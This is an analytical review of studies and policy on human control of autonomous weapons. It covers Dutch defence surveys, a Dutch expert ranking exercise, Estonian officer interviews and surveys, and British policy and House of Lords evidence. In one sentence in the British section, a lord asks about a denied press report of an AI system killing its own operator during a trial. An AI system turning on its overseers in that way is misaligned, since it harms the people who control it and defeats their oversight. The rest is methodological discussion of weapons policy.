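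If the human-operated drone had scored 4 points higher on fairness, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, the result would not have been significant, because the true difference could be zero. But it could also be 12 points, more than the gap in trust she reported. To show that two drones are equally fair, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 5 points, and then collect enough answers to rule out anything bigger.

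In her second pilot, however, 700 online respondents who were given a wider range of stories rated human operators' actions as fairer than those of autonomous weapons. They were mostly Americans with no particular link to the armed forces, so Dutch defence staff may really be different, but it is at least as likely that the Dutch survey missed a modest difference. The same goes for expectations and harm, where the results were also not significant.

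### The civilian comparison

The 2019 article adds a second group, 294 civilians who read the same three versions. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

Like the Dutch staff, these civilians worried more about the autonomous drones and supported the human-operated one more. Their average ratings for trust (40 to 43) and dignity (29 to 31) barely differed across the three versions. They blamed the autonomous drones more than the human-operated one, whereas the Dutch staff blamed the autonomous drones less.

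These results do not establish that people who work in defence care more than civilians about whether a human or a machine fires a weapon, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The defence group was Dutch and almost entirely male, while the civilian group was largely American and 57 per cent male. Neither was a representative sample, and the researchers wrote that they could not compare the two directly.

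*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* does, however, claim "common ground" between the groups on both anxiety and dignity. Its summary states that both groups thought autonomous weapons had less respect for human dignity. The article's own averages for civilians do not support this, so the groups shared only the anxiety.

### An armed system and a roadside bomb team

In 2022 Verdiesen studied what an autonomous system should do while there is still time to choose, whereas in the experiment she had asked people to judge a completed strike. The new study filled a gap in implementing the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which she and her colleagues had already published for supervising autonomous weapons before, during and after their use.

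She invited 33 experts on autonomous systems, and 14 agreed to take part. Three were military personnel, and the others were civilians from the defence ministry, research, policymaking, industry and a non-governmental organisation. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, they met online, in one group of six and one of eight. Two participants filled in their questionnaires at the wrong time, which left 12 usable sets of answers.

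The experts read about soldiers clearing a road of improvised explosive devices (home-made bombs). A system armed with missiles flies overhead to protect them. It keeps out of a restricted zone by itself and has software for recognising faces, weapons and explosives. It detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts had to rank five possible responses and a sixth option, that none of these was acceptable.

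| Option | What the system does | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Also identifies three people as members of an enemy group, with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
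| E | Makes the same identification, shares it with the commander and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| F | None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Before meeting, each expert ranked the options and wrote down one advantage and one disadvantage of each. At the meeting they marked which values each option promoted or threatened, discussed them, and ranked the options again. The researchers converted the rankings into points and added them up for the group.

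The experts preferred every option in which a human decides whether to attack to both options in which the system decides. They did so even though the case favours automatic attack, since the soldiers are on a road with weapons pointing at them and a delay could kill them. The experts recognised this danger, and the advantages they mentioned most were early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response. They weighed these against the risks of responding too late, false identifications, dehumanisation of the target and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Automation bias is also an objection to options B and E, because the person who gives permission may simply approve whatever the system proposes.

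The experts ranked option E, which includes face recognition, below option B, even though it gives the commander more information. One participant was very uncomfortable with what seemed a "big brother" system. A specialist in computer vision thought that 99 per cent was not reliable enough and that the figure only made the system harder to understand. Military participants without that expertise took the same figure as a sign that the system was more reliable. This difference is worrying because a commander asked for permission in the field is more likely to resemble these participants than the specialist.

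The military participants reasoned from hostile intent and from the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. On that view, a weapon aimed at the soldiers may matter more than the name or allegiance of the person holding it, which could be another reason face recognition added little. One military participant wanted the armed forces to think harder about which technology suits which context, and to understand how the technology and their own presence affect the mission. A policymaker said the commander had to receive proper information and be able to review it. Another participant argued that AI can make fewer mistakes than people.

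After the discussion, options C and D swapped places, making automatic attack with face recognition slightly more acceptable than automatic attack without it. Most participants did not think they had changed their order on purpose, so the researchers concluded that discussing values can change people's preferences, sometimes without their noticing. This is weak evidence because only 12 people took part. If the points for C and D were close, one person could have reversed their order. The study also had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion in between, and people often give slightly different answers the second time.

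Option F, "none of the options is acceptable", came last, but this does not show that the experts found automatic attack acceptable. Someone who approves of a warning but would forbid any attack without permission has to rank F low, because they accept at least one option. The ranking shows which options the experts preferred, but not which ones they found acceptable. A separate yes or no question for each option would have shown this.

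The published ranking also doesn't show what the three military participants wanted, because it combines their answers with everyone else's. The researchers defended their small sample by saying that the participants knew a great deal about the subject. That is a good defence when the aim is to collect reasons, and the disagreement over the 99 per cent figure is a useful finding, but 12 rankings don't show what Dutch soldiers in general think.

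### Questions about control

The two studies suggest that people in and around Dutch defence were more comfortable when a human decided on the attack. The experiment included a reasonable number of defence staff but described the human's role poorly. The 2022 study described that role much better, but hardly any of its participants were soldiers.

Neither study asked directly what human control requires. This is odd for the experiment, because control had come up repeatedly while Verdiesen was preparing it. She had interviewed six experts, including two officers from the army and ministry headquarters, and the values she drew from their answers included being in control, being able to recall the weapon, being able to intervene at all times, and meaningful human control. Control also appeared in her preliminary online survey. When she chose which values to test on defence staff, she included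 harm but not control. She later gave this choice as an example of how her own judgement may have shaped the results.

As a result, respondents never had to choose between control through strike approval and control through the deployment decision, although the Dutch government had accepted the deployment decision as sufficient a year earlier. In both scenarios, someone had already sent the system out to protect the convoy or the soldiers on the road. Respondents were not asked whether that decision would have given enough control if the commander had known that the area was empty of civilians, had limited the mission to an hour, or had tested the weapon thoroughly. They were not asked about supervision either, so an officer who insists on approving every strike could have given the same answers as one who only wants a way to abort.

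Both stories also involve a flying system attacking people in a conflict with insurgents. A missile coming towards a ship would be a very different case, as would a column of tanks in a large conventional war, especially if jamming had cut the radio link an operator needs to give permission. The respondents in 2017 had no reason to think about Ukraine, where such jamming later became routine.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a later survey of the public in nine countries, asked more directly whether people agreed that a machine must never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally wrong. These questions identify people who object on principle, however well the weapon performs. The Dutch experiment could not distinguish them from people who would drop their objection if the weapon worked well, because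 children died in every version of its story.

In their comments, two Dutch respondents gave different reasons for wanting a human to decide on attacks. One called a drone a mere instrument and wrote that it may never decide on an attack by itself, because war is a social interaction between human beings. Better software would not answer that objection. The other expected drones to play a major role and wanted a human to decide as long as no algorithm could estimate the harm to civilians well. Even then, this respondent thought, the commander in the field should have the last word.

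## What Estonian officers said in interviews in 2021

Between July and September 2021, researchers from the Estonian Military Academy interviewed 18 officers, non-commissioned officers and civil servants about ground robots and autonomous weapons. They asked who should be held responsible for a machine's decisions and whether states should ban such weapons, two subjects the Dutch experiment did not cover. Janar Pekarev, a major in the Estonian Defence Forces with a law degree, reported the results in *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (Pekarev, 2023) and then in a doctoral dissertation in sociology, *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024).

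A survey from about the same time covers many more people but a narrower subject. In *Tehnoloogia kasutamise kavatsust mõjutavate faktorite analüüs Kaitseväe peastaabi, maaväe ja Kaitseväe Akadeemia*, Saremat (2021) asked 344 officers and cadets whether they would use ground robots and examined what made them more or less willing.

### The robots behind the research

Both studies were connected with iMUGS (integrated modular unmanned ground systems), a European project to develop uncrewed ground vehicles that work alongside soldiers. The project began in 2020, led by the Estonian manufacturer Milrem Robotics. *EDIDP* (2022), a European Commission news article, reports an EU contribution of more than €30 million, about 93 per cent of the total cost, and 13 partners from seven countries.

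In the trial that the Commission describes, French forces at Versailles used three of Milrem's THeMIS vehicles to gather intelligence, bring up supplies and evacuate casualties. The vehicles could follow a soldier, drive along a set route, avoid obstacles and recognise objects. None of these missions required a robot to choose a target and fire at it. But the trial was part of a project under PESCO, the EU's framework for joint defence programmes, and PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)* (2025), a public leaflet, lists fire support among the vehicles' intended jobs, along with transport and reconnaissance.

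The Estonian Military Academy led a study of the social, ethical and legal questions about military robots, with researchers from Estonia, Austria and Norway, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows*. The first robot project ended in 2023, and Defence Industry Europe's *iMUGS 2* reports that a consortium led by Milrem has won nearly €50 million from the European Defence Fund for a successor.

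### Eighteen interviews

Fourteen of the interviewees were officers, ranked from second lieutenant to lieutenant general. Two were non-commissioned officers and two were civil servants. The researchers chose them by set criteria, not at random. Eight knew something about operating a ground robot because they had trained as operators or served in a unit that used one. The other ten had no thorough understanding of robotics or AI. The group included no ordinary soldiers, although Estonia relies heavily on reservists, who would have to work with these machines in a war.

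The interviews were in Estonian and took about an hour each, and all but one were face to face. The researchers had 21 main questions, which they did not show to anyone in advance, and added others when an answer needed explaining. Pekarev, who had served as a commander, a staff officer and a legal adviser, shaped the questions on weapon autonomy, accountability and a ban.

The armed forces did this research on their own people. An interviewer who knows the work can ask better questions, and the interviewees were promised anonymity, but an officer may still hesitate to tell a colleague something that sounds callous or disloyal. The officers do not seem to have held back about the robots, since many doubted that the technology was worth the money.

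The researchers left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined so as not to influence the answers, and encouraged the interviewees to treat them as synonyms. This avoided an argument about terms, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. A weapon can be autonomous without AI, as mines are, and a supply robot can use AI to find its way through a forest without being a weapon. Officers who said that AI should not decide may therefore have been rejecting different things. One may have had in mind a THeMIS with a machine gun, and another the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, which came up in the interviews.

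Pekarev sorted the answers into categories taken from an earlier review of 41 academic articles, then looked for themes the categories had missed. The dissertation also includes a statistical map of which words the interviewees used together, but it adds little evidence. The correlation between "responsible" and "command", for example, is 0.21. The published p-values are consistent with a calculation across 18 interviews, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would show only that two words tended to come up in the same interviews. The findings therefore depend on Pekarev's reading of the transcripts. Pekarev mostly paraphrases the interviewees and describes a view as "near-unanimous" or a "consensus" without saying how many people held it.

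### Fighters and civilians

Almost all the interviewees doubted that a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians. They thought this would be hardest in cities, where fighters may mix with the population. Facial recognition would not solve the problem, because soldiers paint their faces. They added that even professional soldiers find it hard to judge who is a lawful target when the signs are ambiguous.

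These are good reasons to distrust a robot that attacks people at close range, which an armed ground vehicle could become. They apply much less to a ship's gun that fires at missiles or a munition that looks for one type of radar. Pekarev does not report whether the interviewees would have trusted a machine to recognise a tank in an area without civilians, which is the case Roorda used to argue for controlling weapons through the decision to deploy them.

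The interviews also included an argument for autonomous weapons. Machines don't get tired or frightened, or make mistakes under stress as soldiers do, so they might identify some targets more reliably and notice oddities that a person would overlook. Pekarev presents this as a reason to keep an open mind, not as an endorsement, and the officers' near-unanimous doubt about distinction suggests that it was a minority view.

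Both arguments could be right. After two nights without sleep, a sentry might miss a camouflaged vehicle that a sensor would detect. The same sensor might be unable to distinguish a farmer who has come to look at the vehicle from a soldier. A machine could therefore help soldiers find possible targets even if it were bad at identifying which ones they may attack.

### The final decision

The interviewees wanted people to keep the final decision over life and death. In the 2023 article, Pekarev reports that they agreed machines should be "decision-making instruments at best" and should have no discretion to use lethal force.

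Their main reason was that decisions in war depend heavily on circumstances. Commanders have little information and little time, and even experienced ones struggle. A robot might be better than a soldier at securing a position, but the interviewees did not think anyone could turn the decision to use minimal force into simple rules. They regarded AI as a program that can only do what its code allows. They contrasted this with officers, whose superiors often give them a goal and trust them to use their training to choose the method.

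Another argument was that war is a struggle between human wills, and that a machine has no will to impose on an enemy and can't be programmed to be a patriot. Some interviewees saw an advantage in this, since a commander would not have to motivate a robot or deal with its fear. A robot's lack of patriotism is a reason to doubt that robots can replace an army, but it has little bearing on who should control them. Commanders routinely use artillery shells, which also lack patriotism, under human control.

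It is also unclear whether the interviewees took a final decision to mean approving each strike or deciding to deploy the weapon. Suppose an officer sends out an armed robot to attack any enemy armoured vehicle on a certain road during the next hour. The Dutch government could have accepted this as a human decision, but Pekarev's phrase about discretion sounds closer to strike approval. Asking the interviewees about this example could have shown which they meant.

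### The commander's responsibility

The interviewees said that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, the commander who ordered its use should answer for it, not the programmer or the manufacturer. They saw both the soldier who carries out the order and the machine as means of executing it. This goes further than the law, under which a soldier who carries out a plainly unlawful order can also be guilty. Pekarev is not entirely consistent on this point and writes in one place that the human operator remains responsible.

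This answer is simple, which helps because everyone knows before the attack who will have to explain it afterwards. That gives the commander good reason to ask how the weapon behaves. The Dutch advisers argued similarly in 2015 that responsibility shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon.

According to the dissertation's Estonian summary, participants conceded that it might be hard to establish anyone's intent if the AI had behaved unpredictably. They thought the law should settle responsibility in advance to prevent an accountability gap. That is a reasonable wish, but the person the law holds responsible may not deserve the blame, for example if a commander had checked everything there was to check.

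Pekarev discusses this case without attributing the argument to the interviewees. Pekarev accepts that a court might have to dismiss charges against a commander who had no intent, no knowledge and no ability to control the outcome, but argues that using an autonomous weapon is hazardous and that a commander who knows this and uses it anyway has accepted the risk. The argument is most convincing if the risk is high and the commander understands it, and less so if a weapon that years of testing had shown to be safe fails in a way nobody had seen before.

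Ten of the 18 interviewees had no thorough grasp of robotics or AI, and some of them could one day become commanders who give such orders. If commanders alone are to be responsible, they will need much better training than most of these interviewees had received.

### Rank, experience and cost

Many officers were sceptical, especially senior ones. They questioned whether the robots were reliable and practical, and thought the armed forces would have to change their training and thinking to use them. People with hands-on experience were more optimistic about what the robots could do.

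Using a robot may make an officer more favourable to it, but with 18 people it is impossible to separate this from other explanations. Estonian forces had worked with Milrem since 2017, and Saremat writes that a Milrem robot had served with an infantry platoon in Mali in 2019 and 2020, so some officers had more than marketing material to judge by. But officers who were already enthusiastic may have volunteered for the training. Rank and experience may also overlap, since a lieutenant is more likely than a general to have operated a robot. Earlier studies that Saremat cites found the opposite pattern for rank, with senior officers more open to new technology than junior ones.

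The optimism was also about the robots' military potential, so it does not show that the experienced interviewees were happier to let a robot choose whom to shoot.

Much of the scepticism was about people and money. The interviewees feared that autonomous systems would need more staff than they saved, including technicians to run them and lawyers to advise on their use. A bigger headquarters works more slowly and is easier for an enemy to find. Crewed and uncrewed units would have to coordinate their movements, and allies in a coalition might each bring different legal restrictions. Reservists would struggle to keep up with the technology. Most interviewees preferred to spend the money on conventional equipment, because soldiers still did the fighting.

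The interviewees expected AI to matter more in future wars. Some thought armies would build systems mainly to predict and deceive the enemy's systems, since it may be easier for a computer to predict another computer than to predict a person. If they are right, human control becomes harder, because an operator may not notice that the enemy has deceived the system.

### A ban

The interviewees thought a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely, and they generally preferred rules and standards for developing them. They wanted limits to keep human control over military decisions from weakening. These were personal opinions, not the Estonian government's position on new law.

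An officer who expects Russia to ignore a ban may still think that a ban would be good. Pekarev's conclusions on this point also combine the interviews with the civilian focus groups, and according to the Estonian summary, participants disagreed on whether to support a full ban or to continue development step by step under strict rules. The evidence therefore points to a wish for regulation, but it does not show how many officers would have supported a ban if they had thought it would work.

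### Morality for people, not machines

The interviewees wanted a human to make the final decision, which Pekarev describes as a moral imperative for them. Yet most also thought that ethical categories do not apply to machines, and there was a consensus that war tends to negate morality because the aim is to defeat the enemy. The interviewees considered it nearly impossible to train a machine in military ethics and the rules of engagement.

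Pekarev notes that military ethics was not a central concern in the interviews, and suggests that the interviews may not have prompted deeper reflection. The officers seem to have focused on practical matters rather than moral ones, which Pekarev takes as a sign of a pragmatic approach to war.

This explanation is plausible. The interviewees had about an hour for 21 questions, and officers who had just been asked whether a robot works may have kept talking about that. However, two of the three views are fairly consistent with each other. If only people can act rightly or wrongly, then a machine can no more be unethical than a rifle can, and a decision to kill that somebody should be able to justify has to stay with a person. Pekarev comes close to this argument elsewhere in the dissertation, writing that the interviewees thought the ethics depended on how the decision-maker uses and controls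 the system.

The claim that war negates morality is harder to reconcile with the interviewees' other views. They plainly cared about distinguishing civilians and punishing war crimes, which would make little sense if anything were allowed. Someone who believed the claim would also have only practical reasons to prefer a human decision, such as the machine's poor judgement, and better software could remove that objection. The interviewees may have meant something milder, for instance that soldiers have to do things in war that would be wrong in peacetime.

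Alternatively, the moral language may be partly Pekarev's. The categories came from academic literature in which moral objections are prominent, and a paraphrase does not show whether an officer said "it would be wrong" or "it wouldn't work". The difference matters for policy because an officer who thinks an autonomous weapon wouldn't work might accept one after successful trials, while an officer who thinks it would be wrong would not.

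### The civilian focus groups

In spring 2021, before the interviews, a market research company held six online focus groups with 53 civilians, 25 women and 28 men. Four groups spoke Estonian and two spoke Russian. The participants watched a video of an armed Milrem robot attacking a target in a forest and discussed it for about two hours. *Dilemmas of representation in a study of autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2023) gives counts of the civilians' answers, but the dissertation gives no counts for the officers.

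The dissertation's account of the focus groups describes "a complex attitude towards autonomous weapons in the Estonian armed forces". Pekarev is referring to what civilians thought of the armed forces having such weapons, not to what the armed forces thought. The same passage says that participants generally preferred robots to troops for defending the country, and these participants were also civilians. Of the 53 civilians, 22 preferred machines, nine preferred soldiers, and most of the others gave no clear preference. The officers wanted to buy conventional equipment first.

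Participants showed no overall preference between facing enemy soldiers and facing enemy robots. Seventeen preferred soldiers, 16 preferred robots and 20 were undecided, although the same passage reports this as a preference for soldiers.

Civilians and officers agreed that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions. Wolfgang Wagner, a social psychologist on the project, told Research in Estonia that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times. Both groups also placed responsibility mainly on the military chain of command. Pekarev calls this a consensus among the civilians, but their answers were more mixed. They named the commander nine times, the chief of defence seven times, the state five times, and the operator and the software engineer three times each.

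Seven civilians favoured a ban, 13 wanted development to continue and 26 took no position. The article does not account for the remaining seven of the 53 civilians. The large number without a position is probably the most useful result, and one participant suggested asking experts instead of people from the street.

Pekarev had wondered whether the military interviewees would think differently from civilians and concluded that they did not. One explanation in the dissertation is that both groups share basic values. Another is that neither knew much about autonomous weapons, so the officers had not yet formed a professional view. The second explanation has some support, since many of the 18 officers were unfamiliar with the technology. But the comparison is rough, because the civilians talked in groups after watching a video, while the officers answered a longer list of questions individually.

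### Who would use a ground robot

Raido Saremat's survey is more representative than the interviews. It went to all 702 officers and cadets in the Estonian land forces, the headquarters of the Defence Forces and the Military Academy, and 344 (49 per cent) replied. This is a good response rate for an online questionnaire, although people interested in robots may have been more likely to answer. The survey did not cover the navy, the air force or soldiers below officer rank.

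Saremat used the technology acceptance model, which researchers developed in the 1980s to predict whether people would use a computer program. According to the model, people intend to use a technology if they expect it to help them in their work and to be easy to use. Saremat added questions about risk and about respondents' general tendency to trust technology.

The survey measured officers' intention to use robots by which functions they would use them for, and how much. The functions were the six that military planners consider in any operation: command, intelligence, firepower, manoeuvre, protection and logistics.

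Four things together accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in the officers' willingness: how useful they thought the robots were, their age, their trust in technology, and how easy they expected the robots to be to use. According to Saremat's English abstract, perceived risk also played a part in how ease of use affected willingness.

The results show which attitudes go together, but not which causes which. An officer who likes robots for some other reason may rate them as useful, easy to use and trustworthy. Still, it makes sense that usefulness ranks first, and this agrees with the interviews, where officers' doubts were largely about whether the robots would help.

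None of this shows whether the respondents would accept an autonomous attack. Most of the six functions do not involve firing a weapon. A robot that carries ammunition, brings back the wounded or watches a road can drive itself without selecting a target. Even for the firepower function, an officer might picture a gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control.

An officer could therefore give the highest score for willingness and still insist on approving every strike. Another might think that ground robots are useless because they get stuck in bogs, but have no objection to a ship's gun in automatic mode. The survey would count the first as an enthusiast and the second as a sceptic, although the second accepts more autonomy in the use of force. Its results are not evidence that Estonian officers support autonomous weapons.

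### Before the invasion

Both studies predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Pekarev warns about this several times and writes that by 2024 people had come to see drones as a normal part of conventional war.

Some of these answers are probably more dated than others. The interviewees thought it was too early to discuss buying autonomous weapons and that soldiers, not machines, did the fighting. They were judging the technology of the time, and an officer who has since watched cheap drones destroy tanks may well have changed his or her mind. Estonia borders Russia and has a small population, so the argument for replacing soldiers with machines is stronger there than in most of Europe. Armies also have a new reason to want weapons that can finish an attack after jamming cuts contact with the operator.

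The officers' belief that a commander must answer for an attack does not depend on how good the drones are, so the war may not have changed it. That belief may even have grown stronger, since Russian war crimes have kept accountability in the news. Their doubt that autonomous weapons can tell fighters from civilians may have grown or shrunk, because software has improved but the war has also shown how hard people work to deceive it.

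The most likely change in the results of Saremat's survey is that officers would see robots as more useful, which would probably make them more willing to use robots. That would not mean they had become more willing to let a robot choose its own targets.

These are guesses that the two studies cannot confirm. Pekarev (2021) lists the interview questions in Appendix 1, so another researcher could put them to Estonian officers now. A repeat study would be more useful if it also defined autonomy and asked separately about approving a strike and deploying a weapon.

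## British policy and British officers' evidence to Parliament, 2022–2024

In June 2022, the British government published a policy on weapons that use AI. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but the kind of involvement can vary from one weapon to the next. A House of Lords committee took evidence on such weapons during 2023. A retired general told the committee that human control was essential for now because machines make mistakes. A serving lieutenant general, who appeared beside a minister, mostly explained how the forces test equipment and train people.

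### What the policy rules out

The Ministry of Defence set out the policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its paper on how the armed forces should adopt AI. In an annex, the ministry calls it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It repeats the 2017 statement that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

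The older doctrine reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's intent, which no machine could do. The 2022 annex drops that test and describes autonomy as "deciding and acting to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". The pledge now depends on what people do with a weapon and much less on how sophisticated the weapon is. This is an improvement, because a weapon built with today's technology might violate the pledge.

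Under the policy, people can either supervise a system in real time or control it through "operational parameters" that they set beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. It argues that insisting on live supervision in such cases could needlessly restrict the weapon.

The 2022 policy does not require anyone to approve each strike, or even to be able to stop one. It would allow a weapon to operate with people out of the loop if they had set tight enough limits on it. This is close to the Dutch position of 2016, which accepted that people could exercise control through the decision to deploy a weapon. The 2022 policy does not promise to keep "a man in the loop", even if the 2017 pledge could be read that way.

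The ministry also published five ethical principles for military AI, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. Its interviews and workshops included frontline military personnel. The exercise doesn't show what they thought about autonomous weapons, because the ministry doesn't say how many took part or what they told it, and the subject was military AI in general, from office software to weapons.

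### A standard officers can use

The policy is nearly circular, because it requires human involvement to be appropriate and the ministry decides case by case what is appropriate. For example, an artillery officer might have a loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles and cannot be recalled. Under the policy, whether the officer may send it over open farmland for half an hour depends on the context, and so does whether a village at the edge of the area would rule that out.

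Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 made a similar complaint on the day the policy came out. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (2022), he welcomed the recognition that there is a line machines should not cross, but thought the policy lacked detail. Moyes and Merel Ekelhof, whose research on F-16 pilots appears above, were both members of the ministry's AI ethics panel at the time. The panel had helped write the ethical principles, but the ministry had not involved it in the policy on autonomous weapons. In July, after publication, the members discussed the "subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate involvement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022).

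That September, a parliamentarian asked in a written question whether officers would get operational guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie answered for the ministry that officials and military colleagues were still working on it and would develop the concept further. She added that serving military lawyers review every new weapon and that their findings inform the instructions for using it.

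This is a partial answer. An officer could receive clear rules for a particular munition even if the general policy contained none. But the lawyers are checking whether the weapon can be used lawfully, and international humanitarian law doesn't explicitly require human control, so a munition could pass the legal review while it remained unclear how much human involvement British policy requires.

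The ministry set out its main defence in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024). It argued that the right kind of control depends on the weapon's purpose, the surroundings, the threat and the risk of unintended behaviour. Under this argument, a battle at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than an operation in a crowded city.

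The ministry is right that one fixed level of human control would work badly. If every weapon needed a person's approval for each shot, a ship's gun could not use its automatic mode. A rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for a drone hunting people in a city. But the ministry could set several standards. It could, for example, let ships' guns fire automatically at missiles and require that somebody can call off any attack in a town. The two cases in its own reply would be a good place to start.

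### The generals and the committee

The Lords committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with Caution* (2023). The campaign group said the committee's members all came from the core of the political and military establishment. One of them, Lord Houghton of Richmond, had been chief of the defence staff, the professional head of the armed forces.

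General Sir Chris Deverell, a former commander of Joint Forces Command, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 22 June 2023. He said that the use of AI in the Ministry of Defence was "almost zero" and that there was a lot of "innovation theatre" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). By then he was mentoring start-ups through a programme at Oxford's business school.

Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes was still serving, as deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, when he appeared before the committee on 7 September. He sat with James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, and Paul Lincoln, a senior civil servant who was the ministry's second permanent secretary. At the start of the session, the chairman invited the general and the civil servant to join in, "under the guidance of the Minister, obviously" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

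That remark is a good reason not to treat Copinger-Symes's evidence as a personal opinion. Deverell was free to criticise the ministry, but he was one retired officer whom the committee had chosen for his expertise. Both men also came from the same part of the forces, Strategic Command, which was formerly called Joint Forces Command. It holds much of the responsibility for military AI, and people who run a programme tend to see its merits.

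Neither general would personally use these weapons. A sailor at a Phalanx console might be quite happy with automatic fire at missiles, having seen it work in exercises. An infantry soldier who has to walk underneath an armed drone might want much tighter control than any general does, or might want the drone to shoot sooner. Senior officers' testimony cannot establish what lower ranks think. That would require an anonymous survey that reached junior ranks in all three services, with questions about particular weapons.

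### Ship defence and attacks on people

The most permissive phrase about ship defence in the two sessions came from a questioner, Lord Houghton. He suggested to Deverell that a system built purely to defend a ship in an obvious battle could have "almost full autonomy", because the law would be fairly easy to follow there. Deverell neither accepted nor rejected the example. He queried Houghton's categories of AI and then moved on to human control in general.

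In the September session, Cartlidge, the minister, said that the ship-defence gun Phalanx is partly autonomous, but that a commanding officer has to judge the situation and have it switched on. He said it would be fully autonomous if it could switch itself on. Similarly, he said that nobody controls anti-tank mines once they are in the ground, but that people designed them for a specific purpose. Lincoln added that British forces put up signs around minefields.

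If switching a weapon on is enough human involvement, the pledge rules out very little, because armed forces have no use for weapons that switch themselves on. The written policy is stricter. It requires human involvement that is meaningful and suits the context throughout the weapon's life. Cartlidge may only have been simplifying for the committee, but an officer looking for guidance would have learned more about what counts as enough involvement than about what counts as too little. Copinger-Symes left that exchange to the two civilians.

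Deverell was clearer about lethal force, saying that human control is essential today because no weapon is certain to identify a target, choose the right means of attack and hit it lawfully. He did not rule out a machine ever making the decision to kill, and he could imagine one so accurate that this reason for human control would disappear. He accepted that many people would find killing by machines distasteful and that it called for deep thought, but said it would not automatically be unlawful.

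He might therefore drop his objection to autonomous attacks if the technology improved, unlike the Dutch respondent who thought a drone may never decide on an attack by itself.

The difficulty is deciding when the technology is good enough. Deverell said that people often compare new technology with perfection when they should compare it with what happens now, including all the confusion of war. He also said that society rightly holds driverless cars to a very high standard, and that he would do the same for lethal force. These two standards can conflict. If soldiers misidentify five targets in a hundred and a machine misidentifies three, the machine is better than what happens now but may still make far too many mistakes to meet a very high standard. Deverell gave no figure for an acceptable error rate.

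He also thought it odd to have a policy against autonomous weapons without defining them. He defined them as systems designed to detect, analyse and engage targets independently, without direct human control over the individual targeting decisions. This definition seems to cover Phalanx in automatic mode, which Britain already has. Yet Deverell also told the Lords that having autonomous weapons was not British policy, a problem the minister avoided by referring to "fully" autonomous weapons.

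Houghton wanted more freedom for commanders. In September he told the ministry's witnesses that "the soldier in me" hoped battlefield rules would not be too constraining. He thought the weapons would give the greatest advantage when used at the greatest risk, and feared that Britain would be too scared to use them. Copinger-Symes replied that international humanitarian law does not require soldiers to lose, and that the forces wanted to give their people the best tools to win.

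Houghton returned to the subject when the Lords debated the committee's report in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). He called some of the expert witnesses "technical doom-mongers" and thought others had turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an enormously complicated ethical one. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for the committee.

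### Too much trust and too little

Deverell's argument for human control holds only if the human notices when the machine is wrong. The fullest warnings about automation bias came from scientists.

On 25 May 2023, Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that drone pilots get tired and come to rely on the machine while the risks are low, and are then not ready when a dangerous situation suddenly arises. He called it irresponsible to make people decide alongside machines that act in fractions of a second.

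Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, suggested moving control to the planning stage, when people have time to think through what might happen and instruct the machine. He also wanted machines to signal when they are uncertain or meet something new, so that operators gradually learn when to step in. The first idea would avoid hurried decisions by operators, but planners would have to foresee what the weapon will meet.

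Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked about a press report, which the Americans denied, of an AI system that killed its own operator during a trial. General Copinger-Symes answered that after a serious failure the forces would stop using all similar systems until they understood the cause. Otherwise, he said, soldiers, sailors and aviators would not trust or use the equipment.

Trusting a program too much and trusting it too little are both real dangers, and the same unit could go from one to the other. General Copinger-Symes explained that a program that learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in green European countryside may do badly in a desert. Developers can add artificial pictures with other backgrounds, but he agreed that they can never remove every bias. A crew that had used the program successfully in Germany could rely on it too much on its first day in the desert, then refuse to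 use it at all after a bad mistake.

The ministry's witnesses also saw AI as a remedy for human weakness. Lincoln said that people who are cold, wet, tired and hungry make more mistakes, and that better information from a machine would help them. That may well be true, but Ramchurn expected tired people to rely on the machine, so those who would benefit most from its advice would also be the least likely to question it when it was wrong.

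### What commanders would need to learn

Deverell did not think the training would be excessive. Commanders already learn what each weapon can do and combine that knowledge with the law and the rules of engagement. He believed experts could describe an autonomous weapon's abilities and limits clearly enough for a commander to use it with a very low, though not zero, risk of error.

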